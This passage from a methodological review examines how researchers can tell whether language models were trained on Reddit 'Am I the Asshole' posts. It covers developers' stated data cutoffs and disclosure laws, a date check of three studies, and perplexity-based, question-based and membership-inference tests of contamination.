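The rows from Google down describe models that their developers have since replaced, so they show what these companies disclosed in 2024 and 2025, which may differ from what they disclose now. OpenAI gives the day of its cutoff, while most of the others give only the month. A cutoff of "January 2025" could mean any day that month, so a cautious researcher would only use posts from February or later.

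### Why one date can mislead

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the vast majority of GPT-4's pre-training data ends in September 2021. It adds in a footnote that both the pre-training and post-training data contain a small amount of more recent data, but people who repeat the cutoff usually leave this out.

A small amount of pre-training data can still include many AITA threads. If a post and its leading comments come to 2,000 tokens, all 10,826 posts in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's seven-model study, with their comments, would total about 22 million tokens, or roughly 0.002% of a one-trillion-token corpus. A developer could include every one of those threads and still truthfully describe the newer data as a small amount. OpenAI's wording is compatible with its having done so, but doesn't make it likely.

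Meta's model card for Llama 2 gives September 2022 as the cutoff for pre-training data but adds that some tuning data is more recent, up to July 2023, the month of release. The first date alone therefore misses up to ten months of newer data. The practical risk of contamination from this data is probably small. Meta's report on Llama 2 describes 27,540 example answers and about 1.4 million comparisons between answers, collected mainly from paid annotators. Annotators could have pasted in AITA stories as prompts, but they had no obvious reason to do this often.

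A cutoff date can also become wrong when the developer changes a model but keeps its name. In an older documentation page, preserved on an unofficial mirror, OpenAI promised fixed versions of every model except chatgpt-4o-latest, which pointed to whichever GPT-4o version the ChatGPT app was using. In January 2025, OpenAI's release notes announced that it had extended the training data cutoff of GPT-4o in ChatGPT from November 2023 to June 2024. A post from February 2024 was therefore newer than the app's GPT-4o cutoff in December 2024, but no longer newer in February 2025.

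Those release notes are also relevant to Paleka and colleagues' experiment with the Biden–Xi meeting of November 2023. OpenAI's developer documentation listed GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023, while the release notes listed November for the earlier ChatGPT version. The versions may have differed, but the simplest explanation is that October was an approximate date.

DeepSeek routinely uses undated names. Its service offers the model as deepseek-chat, and during 2025 the company pointed that name to several successive versions of V3. The GPT-6 Astra page lists gpt-6-astra, without a date, as the model's default snapshot. Researchers using undated names can record the date of every call and usually look up which version was live that day in the developer's change log.

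### What outside pressure has produced

Voluntary disclosure has not been improving. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they publish about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was one of the subjects companies disclosed least about. The researchers also revised the indicators and added companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the fall in the average does not reflect changes in disclosure alone. Still, researchers can't rely on competition to make developers publish training dates.

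The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used for training, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Under the template, providers give the month and year in which they last acquired or collected training data. This date covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning, so it is the closest thing in any official document to *e*, the last day the developer added new text.

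Several other fields in the template would help show whether a model was trained on AITA posts. For text that a provider's own crawlers collected, the template asks for the period of crawling and a list of the largest web domains, normally the top 10% by amount of content. Reddit would very likely appear on that list if the provider had crawled it at scale. The template asks for much less about licensed data. A provider must disclose whether it has licensing agreements with rights holders and for what types of content, but it needn't name the licensors. Google and OpenAI both license Reddit's data and most likely obtain recent threads that way, so their domain lists could omit Reddit even if they trained on those threads. The overall collection date would still have to cover licensed data.

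The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation duties but not from this one. The law could therefore lead to a published date even for an old open model such as Mistral 7B, if it still falls within the Act's scope. But the template lets providers of older models explain gaps where they can no longer recover the information, which seems likely for a model from 2023.

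California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to train their generative AI systems. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians. The summary must include the period in which the data was collected, with a notice if collection is ongoing, and when the developer first used the datasets. The law defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning, so it also covers post-training.

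A developer can meet the requirement on the period of collection without giving the last date that a time split needs for a particular model. It can describe its datasets together and add that collection is ongoing. The date of first use doesn't help either, because it marks when a dataset's use began. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted statements around the deadline, but the cutoffs they give for individual models remain the more practical source for dating a specific version.

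xAI sued to stop the law days before it took effect. It argued that the disclosures would destroy the value of its trade secrets, that California was unconstitutionally compelling it to speak, and that the requirements were too vague. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. The trade-secret argument is much weaker for dates than for lists of sources. A competitor could learn something from the names of a company's datasets, but it is hard to see what it would gain from knowing that collection ended in May and not in March, particularly when most developers already advertise a cutoff.

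### Checking the three Berkeley studies

The dates that are public allow a check of the three studies by Sachdeva and van Nuenen. The table below uses three marks:

- "Safe" means that the developer had released the model before users wrote the posts.
- "Unsafe" means that the developer's own stated dates for training data include the posts.
- "Unknown" covers everything else, including models with an early stated cutoff but a later release.

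"Unsafe" means only that the dates do not rule out the model having been trained on the posts. If the model was released during a study's window, the table splits the window.

The exact model version is sometimes uncertain. In the debate study, Sachdeva and van Nuenen referred to Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek by names without dates. The seven-model study's methods section lists its models by name and, for the open ones, size. "Or later" marks models with more than one released version that fits the description.

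| Study and window | Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, 1 October 2022 to 26 March 2023 | GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 1 March 2023 or later | Unknown |
| | GPT-4 | September 2021, with some newer data | 14 March 2023 or later | Unknown |
| | Claude 3 Haiku | August 2023 | March 2024 | Unsafe |
| | PaLM 2 Bison | February 2023 | May 2023 or later | Unsafe to February, unknown for March |
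| | Llama 2 7B, chat version | September 2022; tuning data to July 2023 | July 2023 | Unsafe |
| | Mistral 7B | None | September 2023 or later | Unknown |
| | Gemma 7B | None | February 2024 or later | Unknown |
| Debates, 1 January to 31 March 2025 | GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | 14 April 2025 | Unknown |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 (knowledge), November 2024 (training) | 24 February 2025 | Unknown to 24 February, then safe |
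| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Mid-2024 | 5 February 2025 | Unknown to 5 February, then safe |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | None | 29 September 2025 | Unknown |
| | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | December 2023 | July 2024 | Safe |
| Altered posts, January to March 2025 | GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | As above | As above | As above |
| | DeepSeek V3 | None | December 2024, updated 24 March 2025 | Safe if the first version, otherwise unknown to 24 March |
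| | Qwen2.5 72B | None | September 2024 | Safe |

The first study fares worst, partly because of when its posts were collected. Sachdeva and van Nuenen gathered them before Reddit restricted its API in April 2023, and only two of the seven models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, existed by then. The posts' date range may have suited those two, but the researchers had to match the other five to it afterwards.

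The statement that the researchers used versions "whose training data did not overlap" with the study window is most clearly wrong for Claude Haiku. The study cites Anthropic's Claude 3 model family, and no earlier Claude model was called Haiku. Anthropic's help page gives August 2023 as the end of the training data for Claude 3 Opus, and the model card gives the same month for all three sizes. The last post in the study dates from 26 March 2023, so every post is at least four months older than the cutoff. Reddit's robots.txt did not bar all crawlers at that time.

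PaLM 2 has the same problem on a smaller scale. Google's cloud documentation gave February 2023 as the end of its training data, so the data covers the first five of the six months. For Llama 2, the answer depends on the stage of training. Its pre-training cutoff falls just before the window opens on 1 October 2022. This must be a coincidence, since Meta published the model after the researchers had collected the posts. The newer tuning data spans the whole window, and the researchers presumably used the chat version, which Meta tuned on that data, because they needed a model that follows instructions. Llama 2 is therefore "unsafe" under the rule, though given the kind of data used for tuning, it is unlikely that the model was trained on many of these threads.

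Whether Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B were trained on the threads is unknown because neither developer gave a date for its training data. Mistral released its model six months after the window closed, and Google released Gemma about eleven months after, so both had enough time to collect the threads. Google described Gemma's training text as mostly web documents, mathematics and code, which may or may not include Reddit.

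The five later models' agreement with the crowd was low, which suggests that all this did little damage to the verdicts. Even Claude Haiku, whose training period covers every post, agreed with the crowd less than GPT-4 did. But this evidence comes from the models' behaviour, whereas the researchers presented the dates as the safeguard.

Contamination is less likely in the debate study. Neither size of Llama 3.1 can have trained on the posts, because Meta released both more than five months before the first one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't have trained on posts from the last 35 days of the 90-day window, nor Gemini 2.0 Flash on those from the last 54, assuming that Google's undated model name still pointed to the version released in February. For these two models' earlier posts, and for all of GPT-4.1's, the stated cutoffs are at least a month before the posts and usually much more. Those posts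 could be contaminated only if the models' post-training data was newer than the stated cutoffs, which is possible but probably affected few threads.

The study's claim that the posts were "likely excluded" from the models' training data doesn't fit DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025, six months after the last post. The company's report on the model describes further training on more than 900 billion tokens, after additional training for V3.1 that summer, but gives no dates for the text. The researchers added DeepSeek as an extension to the main experiment and accessed it through deepseek-chat. They call it V3.2 in the main text and V3.2-Exp in the appendix. These are separate releases, from December and September 2025 respectively, but both came after the last post, so the claim doesn't fit either one.

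DeepSeek's opening verdict was NTA on about 91% of the posts. Because the posts were disputed, a model that recalled individual threads should have given more varied verdicts. The dates can't rule out contamination, but a strong default towards NTA explains the result better than recall does.

In their study of altered posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva list DeepSeek V3 without a version date, which would have shown whether they used the original release or the March 2025 update. The original came out days before the window opened and would be safe for every post, while the update would be safe only for the last week. The version also matters in their smaller test of four reasoning models. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and an update under the same name that May, so the first version is safe for most of the window and the second for none of it.

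Qwen2.5 72B is safe from contamination even though Alibaba published no cutoff for it. Anthropic published a clear cutoff for Claude Haiku, but that model is still at risk. The researchers could use release dates to check their debate results without running new debates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash are both safe on posts written after 24 February 2025, or about 390 of the 1,000 posts if they are spread evenly over the window. If the two models change their verdicts as often on those posts as on earlier ones, contamination is unlikely to have affected the debate results.

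## Measuring from outside what a model has seen

Researchers can test a model directly if it has no stated cutoff or they don't trust the stated one. They have become fairly good at estimating when a model's knowledge of a large source such as Wikipedia fades. They are much worse at telling whether a model has seen one particular text, which is what researchers using AITA posts would most like to know.

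### Perplexity and dated versions of a text

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the usual method for a whole source. It relies on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

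where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its perplexity is about 2.8, as if it had been choosing each time among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean that it predicted every token with certainty. Training on a text lowers a model's perplexity on that text and, less strongly, on texts that resemble it.

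The researchers applied this to Wikipedia, where articles keep changing and the old versions remain available:

1. They took about 5,000 of the most edited articles and collected one version of each per month, from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They computed a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values and averaged the rest.
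4. They rescaled the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1, because raw perplexities are not comparable between unrelated models.
5. They took the month with the lowest value as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The article on Liverpool, for example, changes a little from month to month, and a model should best predict the version closest to what it trained on most. Sometimes it predicts one version only slightly better than the others, so Cheng, Marone and colleagues advise treating the effective cutoff as a range of dates.

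The method worked well on models with a simple training history. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J trained on the Pile, a public collection whose copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2020, and all three had their lowest perplexity around that month. Model size made little difference to the estimated date. Samples of 100 articles gave the same dates as the full set, but the perplexity curves became erratic with only 50.

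News articles don't normally change after publication, so the researchers could not compare versions. Instead, they took 500 different *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 and looked for when perplexity began to rise. It rose in early 2020, when the models' web data ended. This test is closer to the Reddit case than the version comparison is, since Reddit posts also accumulate and mostly stay unchanged. However, it is weaker evidence because Covid-19 began to dominate the news in those same months and would have made articles harder to predict for any model without later data. All the models tested had web data ending by 2020, so the researchers could not check how the curve looks for a model trained on newer data.

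### Why the estimate can be years too early

RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. To find out why, Cheng, Marone and colleagues searched the training data of several open models for text resembling their Wikipedia articles and matched each result to the most similar monthly version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023.

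Most of the old text came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that publishes large snapshots of the web. A 2023 snapshot contains many copies of Wikipedia articles in versions going back to 2016. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers, and even some exact ones. A recent version that appears once is therefore outnumbered by slightly different older versions.

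An effective cutoff is the wrong date to use for a time split, because the low point shows the period most of the training text comes from, and a time split needs the date of the latest training text. A researcher who treated everything after mid-2019 as unseen by RedPajama would include nearly four years of possibly contaminated text in the test set.

FalconRW's developers excluded every page from Wikipedia's domain, but the model's perplexity on Wikipedia was still lowest around January 2020 because its training data included copies of the articles from other sites. Excluding Reddit's domain would presumably also leave copies of popular AITA stories in the data.

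### Dated questions about the news

Calculating perplexity requires the probability of every token in a supplied text, which companies that sell access to closed models often don't provide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions instead. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had DeepSeek V3 draft about 8,400 questions from them. They then hand-picked 1,713 whose answers nobody could have known before the event, roughly seven for each week. They give "who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024" as an example of a suitable question. They rejected questions about scheduled events, such as the date of a religious holiday.

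Each model had to answer briefly or write that it didn't know. DeepSeek V3 scored the answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its scores closely matched those of two human annotators on 500 questions. Arranged by date, the scores should stay high while the model has data and then drop. To find the drop, the researchers used a change-point algorithm called PELT, which divides the series into segments so as to minimise

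$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1} C(\text{segment}_j) + \beta m$$

Here *C* measures how badly a single level fits the scores in a segment, *m* is the number of change points and *β* is the penalty for each one. The algorithm adds a change point only if doing so improves the fit by more than *β*. It can find several change points, which is useful if a developer added some data later than the rest.

The benchmark covers over 30 models. This selection includes some from the AITA studies or close relatives of them:

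| Model | Developer's date | Date the model gave when asked | Detected change points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | August 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 |
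| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April 2023, August 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | September 2021 or 2023 | June 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | None | September 2023 | September 2023, July 2024 |

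Grok 4 comes closest to the expected pattern. It averaged about 1.7 out of 2 until late 2024, then its score fell and its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77% of questions. The timing agrees well with xAI's stated cutoff date. DeepSeek V3's developer gives no cutoff date, so the detected date of July 2024 is useful. It suggests that the March 2025 version knew little about the news of early 2025, when users wrote the posts used in the debate study and the study of altered posts.

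The declared, detected and self-reported cutoff dates all differ for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the declared date, and the self-reported date was two years earlier still. Even the declared date is uncertain, since *Re-Search* (2026) lists it as June 2024, citing the same kind of official documentation. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI included some text up to mid-2024 but that the model's reliable knowledge ends much earlier. The model scored only 0.72 in its best period and got few of the answers right anyway, so a small amount of later data would be hard to detect. For a time split, the declared date would be the best of the three to use, followed by the detected date and then the self-reported one.

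The two Claude 3 models show how much a detected date depends on the model's abilities. Anthropic gives August 2023 as the training cutoff for both. The benchmark detected a change in that month for Opus, the largest of the family, but for Haiku it detected only one change, in January 2023. Haiku refused 74% of the questions, which left the algorithm little data. In the seven-model study, Haiku's detected date would make the posts from February and March 2023 count as newer than its training data, even though they fall within Anthropic's stated training period.

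The change point in February 2023 probably doesn't mark the end of a training stage, because Pęzik and colleagues' results place one between 19 and 26 February for at least eleven models from nine developers, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a stage in the same week. This casts doubt on their suggestion that Claude Sonnet 4 first trained on data up to early 2023 and later received a smaller amount of newer material. Perhaps the questions become harder at that point, or the web text that all developers collect becomes sparser. Either would lower every model's scores at once. The last change point, where performance collapses, is more reliable because it varies between models and is often close to the stated cutoff date.

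### Why asking the model is unreliable

Most of the cutoff dates that models gave when asked were too early, often by more than a year. A model has no record of its own training, so it produces a plausible date as it produces any other text. Most of what its training data contains about cutoffs must concern older models. GPT-OSS-120B and OpenChat 3.5, which come from different developers, both answered September 2021, the date OpenAI published for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both may have learned a sentence that ChatGPT had repeated to millions of users. Pęzik and colleagues offer two other explanations for GPT-OSS-120B's answer: the developer may have tuned the model to make cautious claims, or the model may be poor at assessing itself.

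Developers can also tune a model to state the official date. In that case a correct answer adds nothing to the documentation.

Asking a model whether it knows a particular fact has a similar weakness. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tests GPT-5, GPT-4o and two other large models. It measures how often they get facts right, on 1,340 facts where guessing would score about 27%, and separately how often they claim to know facts, on a larger set of 2,226. A model can claim to know more or less than it does, so its claims can't replace a test of its knowledge.

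Training a model to decline questions can also distort the dated-question method. GPT-4o refused 99% of the benchmark's questions about events after October 2023, but it could have done so either because it lacked the knowledge or because it had learned not to discuss anything past its official cutoff. Paleka and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4o in their Biden–Xi example, which suggests that the benchmark could miss knowledge the model has. An easy way to check would be to repeat the benchmark's questions with a later cutoff in the system prompt, like the one they used.

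Other evidence suggests that models know things from after their stated cutoffs. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo could still answer some questions about the period up to April 2022, seven months past its official cutoff. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *Re-Search* cites a public summary in which DeepSeek says it collected data no later than about May 2025. It also cites an audit of the model's behaviour by Jia (2026), which estimates an effective cutoff of July 2025. That two-month difference is within the error expected of such an audit, but both cases support leaving a buffer after a stated cutoff.

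### Information that enters during the test

A model can also receive newer information during the test. The system prompt can supply it, as in the Claude app, but testers can avoid this by using a developer's programming interface and writing the system prompt themselves.

Web search is harder to control. In forecasting tests, researchers often let a model search the web but restrict it to pages from before a chosen date. Paleka and colleagues found this restriction "highly unreliable". Site owners update pages without changing the publication date, newer comments and sidebars appear beside old articles, and the search engine may have the date wrong. In one example, they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and allowed only results from January to September of that year. One result, with a claimed date of 14 January, highlighted the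 prize, which the committee announced in October.

Even when search results are correctly dated, their order can leak information about later events, because the engine ranks old pages with a system shaped by those events. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 ranked pages on American politics highly, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute.

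Date restrictions on search work especially badly for AITA threads. The page carries the date of the post, but the comments and verdict are added to it later, so a search limited to the day of the post could still return them. Paleka and colleagues suggest remedies such as searching only reliably dated sources, keeping archived copies of the web for different periods, and ranking results by simple word matching. That effort might be worthwhile for forecasting, which needs outside facts, but when a model is judging a family quarrel, the post normally contains everything it needs, so the tester can just switch search off.

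### Testing for a single text

The simplest way to check whether a model has seen a particular post is to give it the post's title and ask what happened or what the verdict was. A correct verdict is weak evidence, since a model that always guessed NTA would be right about three times in four. Correct details that aren't in the title are much stronger evidence. If a model given only a title about refusing to buy Plan B described the locked cabinet and the comparison with a cup of coffee, it would almost certainly have seen the thread or a retelling of it.

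A second approach is to give the model the opening of a text and ask it to continue. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) samples several continuations and scores them by how many short sequences of words they share with the real one. This method needs only the model's output, so it also works on closed models. Long passages of identical wording are strong evidence that the model has seen the text, but short shared phrases are weak evidence on AITA because many posts there follow the same pattern of ages, relationships and a closing question.

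The continuation score is one form of membership inference, a family of tests that try to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The oldest common version uses the quantity inside the perplexity formula. The tester computes the loss,

$$L(x) = \log \text{PPL}(x)$$

and classifies the text as a member of the training data if *L*(*x*) falls below a chosen threshold. This confuses familiar texts with easy ones, because a model predicts a string of clichés well whether or not it has seen it. A refinement called Min-K% Prob looks only at the tokens that the model found least likely, on the theory that an unseen text usually contains a few very surprising words.

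Researchers evaluate such tests on texts whose membership in the training data they know or think they know. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Membership inference tests do badly on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two possible reasons. Developers train models on huge collections and often use each text only once, so a single text may leave hardly any trace. Texts in the training data also share so much wording with texts outside it that the distinction between them is blurred. Both problems affect AITA posts, because a model may have trained on a post only once unless other sites copied it widely, and thousands of other posts use the same phrases.

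### When the test detects the date instead

Some membership tests nevertheless scored well because of a flaw in how researchers had chosen the texts. In WikiMIA, a popular test set, Wikipedia articles from before 2023 count as members and later ones as non-members. The two groups therefore differ in age as well as membership, and a test could separate them by checking for mentions of 2023 events, without using any information about the model.

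Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, showed this without using a language model. They trained a simple classifier on word counts alone and applied it to six datasets that researchers had used to evaluate membership inference. In all six, the supposed members and non-members differed strongly. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and adds that careful matching doesn't fully solve the problem, because two groups of texts may look alike on average and still contain unusual items that distinguish them.

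Pythia's training data is public, so *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) could compare text that was in the training data with text from the same sources that was not. Methods such as Min-K% Prob, which had seemed to work on WikiMIA, turned out to distinguish "concepts across different temporal phases" rather than membership in the training data. No single method worked on all 20 parts of the Pile tested. Newer test sets can have the same fault. *N-Gram Coverage* uses an updated WikiMIA among its tests and acknowledges that moving the boundary to 2024 probably doesn't fix the date problem.

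Suppose a researcher takes 500 AITA threads from 2021 that were likely in a model's training data and 500 posted after its release that could not have been, and a membership test separates them with an AUC of 0.8. The older threads often mention lockdowns, vaccines and postponed weddings. If a classifier that uses only word frequencies also reaches 0.8, the result shows only that the two groups come from different years.

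Using texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference. Some researchers compared papers from the month before the OpenLLaMA model's cutoff with papers from the month after. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) considers this an improvement but finds that problems remain. It can be hard to confirm that similar texts from after the cutoff are non-members, and the method reveals little about members from long before it, because suitable non-members from the same period are missing. The method also needs a reliable cutoff date, which AITA researchers often lack.

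A model released before any of the posts in either group were written would be a useful control. It cannot have seen any of them, so if it also predicts the earlier posts better, the difference comes from the texts. Only a larger difference in the newer model would suggest that it had trained on the earlier posts.

### When a model recalls nothing

Two recent papers show why a model's failure to recall a text doesn't establish that it never saw the text, even though successful recall can be strong evidence that it did.

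*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) studied what models do when a supplied passage contradicts what they know. To find out what each model knew, Lai and Huang first asked questions without any passage. Five models answered 1,825 questions about notable events from January 2020 to April 2024, all before the models' stated cutoffs. Scores ranged from 749 correct answers for DeepSeek-V3 to 1,422 for GPT-5.1, so the models failed on between 22% and 59% of questions about events that the press had covered and that their training data very probably included. A Reddit thread gets far less coverage than a notable event, so a model could easily train on a thread and be unable to recall it.

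The wording of the prompt also affected whether a model gave an answer it knew. Lai and Huang gave the models passages containing a false answer, along with different instructions. On 552 questions, GPT-5.1 resisted the false answer under a neutral prompt but accepted it when told to check the passage and treat it as the main source. When warned that the passage might mislead, it again answered 546 of the 552 correctly, so a test with only one prompt could have missed knowledge the model had.

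Correct answers can also mislead, because older information can answer some questions about later events. Six models, given no passage, still correctly answered between 1.3% and 10% of 1,802 questions about events after the cutoffs. One question, filed under April 2026, asks what office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia from 2018 to 2022. Another asks when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, a date the company had announced years earlier. Reposted AITA stories pose the same problem, since the original posts may predate the cutoff.

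Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, used recall to check for contamination. Their system proposes research ideas, and they compared its proposals with real papers published on or after 1 January 2026. They picked ten of those papers at random, gave five models only the titles, and asked each model to describe the contents. None of the 50 answers showed knowledge of the paper.

A model that could recognise one target paper in ten by its title would still miss all ten in the sample about 35% of the time, so the result does not rule out that the models had seen some of the target papers. One of the five models, GPT-OSS-120B, came out in August 2025, before any of the target papers, so it could not have recognised them. The check gave the same result for the four models released later, so it cannot show whether they had seen any of the papers. Running the check on older papers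 that the models had very likely seen would show how often a title is enough for a model to recall a paper.

Liu and colleagues concede most of this, writing that a title-only test cannot detect "latent, paraphrased, or method-level memory" and therefore can't rule out contamination. A model might fail to identify an AITA thread from its title but, when given the whole post, still restate an argument from the top comment.

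### Applying the methods to Reddit posts

Both *Dated Data* and *LLMLagBench* tested their methods on encyclopedia articles and news. A cutoff measured on news can't be assumed to hold for Reddit, because developers obtain news and Reddit data by different routes and only some have a licence for Reddit's live data.

Researchers could apply the perplexity method to AITA by sorting posts by month and looking for a lasting rise in perplexity, as with the *New York Times*. This should be possible for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, two open models from the seven-model study whose developers gave no training date. That study alone has around 1,800 posts a month, which would be a large enough sample. However, it covers only six months, and joining its posts to an older collection with different filters could create a jump where the two meet. The rise may also be faint, because quarrels about weddings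 and housework change more slowly than the news.

The wording of a thread's top comment is better evidence of whether a model has seen the discussion than the post or the verdict label. A low perplexity on the post doesn't show whether the model saw the replies. The label is no use as evidence, because a model that judges the case well on its own would also give the crowd's label a high probability. A researcher could measure how well the model predicts the top comment given the post, and compare the result with that of an older model released before the thread existed. A newer model may predict comments better in general, so the comparison also needs threads that neither model can have seen. An unusually large advantage on one comment would be a reason to exclude the thread, but the lack of one would not be a reason to trust it.

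Researchers could use OLMo, whose pre-training data is public, to check how well these tests work on Reddit. They could look up which AITA threads the data contains and see whether the tests identify them. Any threads that the OLMo team's filters removed could serve as non-members from the same months. Because the filters selected on wording and quality, researchers should first check whether a word-count classifier can easily tell the two groups apart.

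## Comparing scores on posts from before and after the cutoff

If a model has memorised part of a test, it should do worse on items written after its training data ends, which it cannot have memorised. Researchers call this drop post-cutoff decay and often read it as a sign of contamination. The comparison is easy to run because it needs only dated items and a cutoff date, and it works on closed models. It also measures the effect on the score, whereas membership inference is used to detect traces of a particular text.

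Researchers first used the method on programming problems, which are dated and have answers a computer can check. Roberts and colleagues, in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (2024), found that GPT models' success on problems from the sites Codeforces and Project Euler varied with release date in a way that suggested contamination. Several models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, later scored clearly lower on newer problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems that its developers keep adding to.

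A correct program stays correct, so coding scores from different years are largely comparable. On AITA, the correct answer depends on who voted, so a fall in the score is harder to interpret. But even when the answers are fixed, a drop in scores after the cutoff has proved a less reliable sign of contamination than it first seemed.

### Decay depends on how researchers write the questions

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that whether scores fall after the cutoff can depend on how researchers turn the source material into questions. They began with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions from theorems in the papers, each with one definite answer that took more than five steps to reach. Filtering left 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers, spread roughly evenly over the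 26 months. The researchers gave these questions to eight models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Meta, without web search. The models' stated cutoffs ranged from October 2023 to January 2025.

The models scored an average of 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from after their cutoffs (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). In physics, all eight models scored higher on the later questions, by 3.6 points on average. In mathematics, six scored higher and two scored lower, with an average gain of 0.8 points.

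The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because Zhang and colleagues treated each model's result in each subject as one of 16 independent observations. The eight models answered the same questions, and their cutoffs fall within 15 months of each other. If the later physics questions were easier, all eight models would score higher on them. The researchers suggest that a growing number of papers on arXiv may contain more trivial results, which would make later questions easier. Easier later questions could also hide a real advantage on the older papers.

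They then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five meaningful terms from each paper's abstract, and found decay. On papers from an earlier study, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower when the papers came after their cutoffs. On 400 papers from the new collection, three other models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower. Those 400 papers gave 2,000 blanks, split about evenly between the two periods, so the standard error of each difference is roughly two points and none of the three drops is clearly distinguishable from zero.

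Zhang and colleagues also used o4-mini to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to March 2024, changing names, settings and test values but keeping the method of solution. For example, a problem about round brackets became the same problem about square brackets. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown decay on the original problems but no longer showed clear decay on the rewritten ones. The paper presents this result in a graph without stating the size of the change, so it is hard to judge how much decay remained.

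A third experiment used multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia. After rewriting, GPT-3.5 Turbo's fall shrank from 2.65 points to 0.62, and GPT-4's fall of 1.04 points became a rise of 2.81. GPT-4o-mini's fall only shrank from 7.59 points to 4.99. It makes sense that most of the fall remained, because rewording a question can't help a model answer it if the model has never read about the event. The reported gaps also don't show whether a gap closed because scores on old items fell, which suggests lost recall, or because scores on new items rose, which doesn't.

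To look for a mechanism, the researchers used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and picked 40 papers known to be in that data. They estimated how strongly each of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, influenced the model's answers. For fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first for influence 77.5% of the time and was always in the top three. For questions written by o4-mini, it ranked first 17.5% of the time and was in the top three 25% of the time. The source paper would be expected to rank higher for fill-in-the-blank questions, which copy most of its abstract. But the results also show that a model can draw little on a paper it trained on when answering a question derived from that paper.

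A model whose scores don't drop after the cutoff may therefore still have seen the source material in training, as Zhang and colleagues stress. Training on the source may not have helped it with the new form used in the test, or the newer items may have been easier, offsetting its advantage on the old ones.

If a model can recall AITA threads from its training, decay is more likely to appear when it reads the original posts than when it reads retellings, because the originals contain the exact wording it may have trained on. Russo and colleagues used retellings, which resemble the rewritten programming problems. If their models had shown no decay, that would have been some reassurance that recall wasn't raising the scores, but it would not have shown that the models had never trained on the threads.

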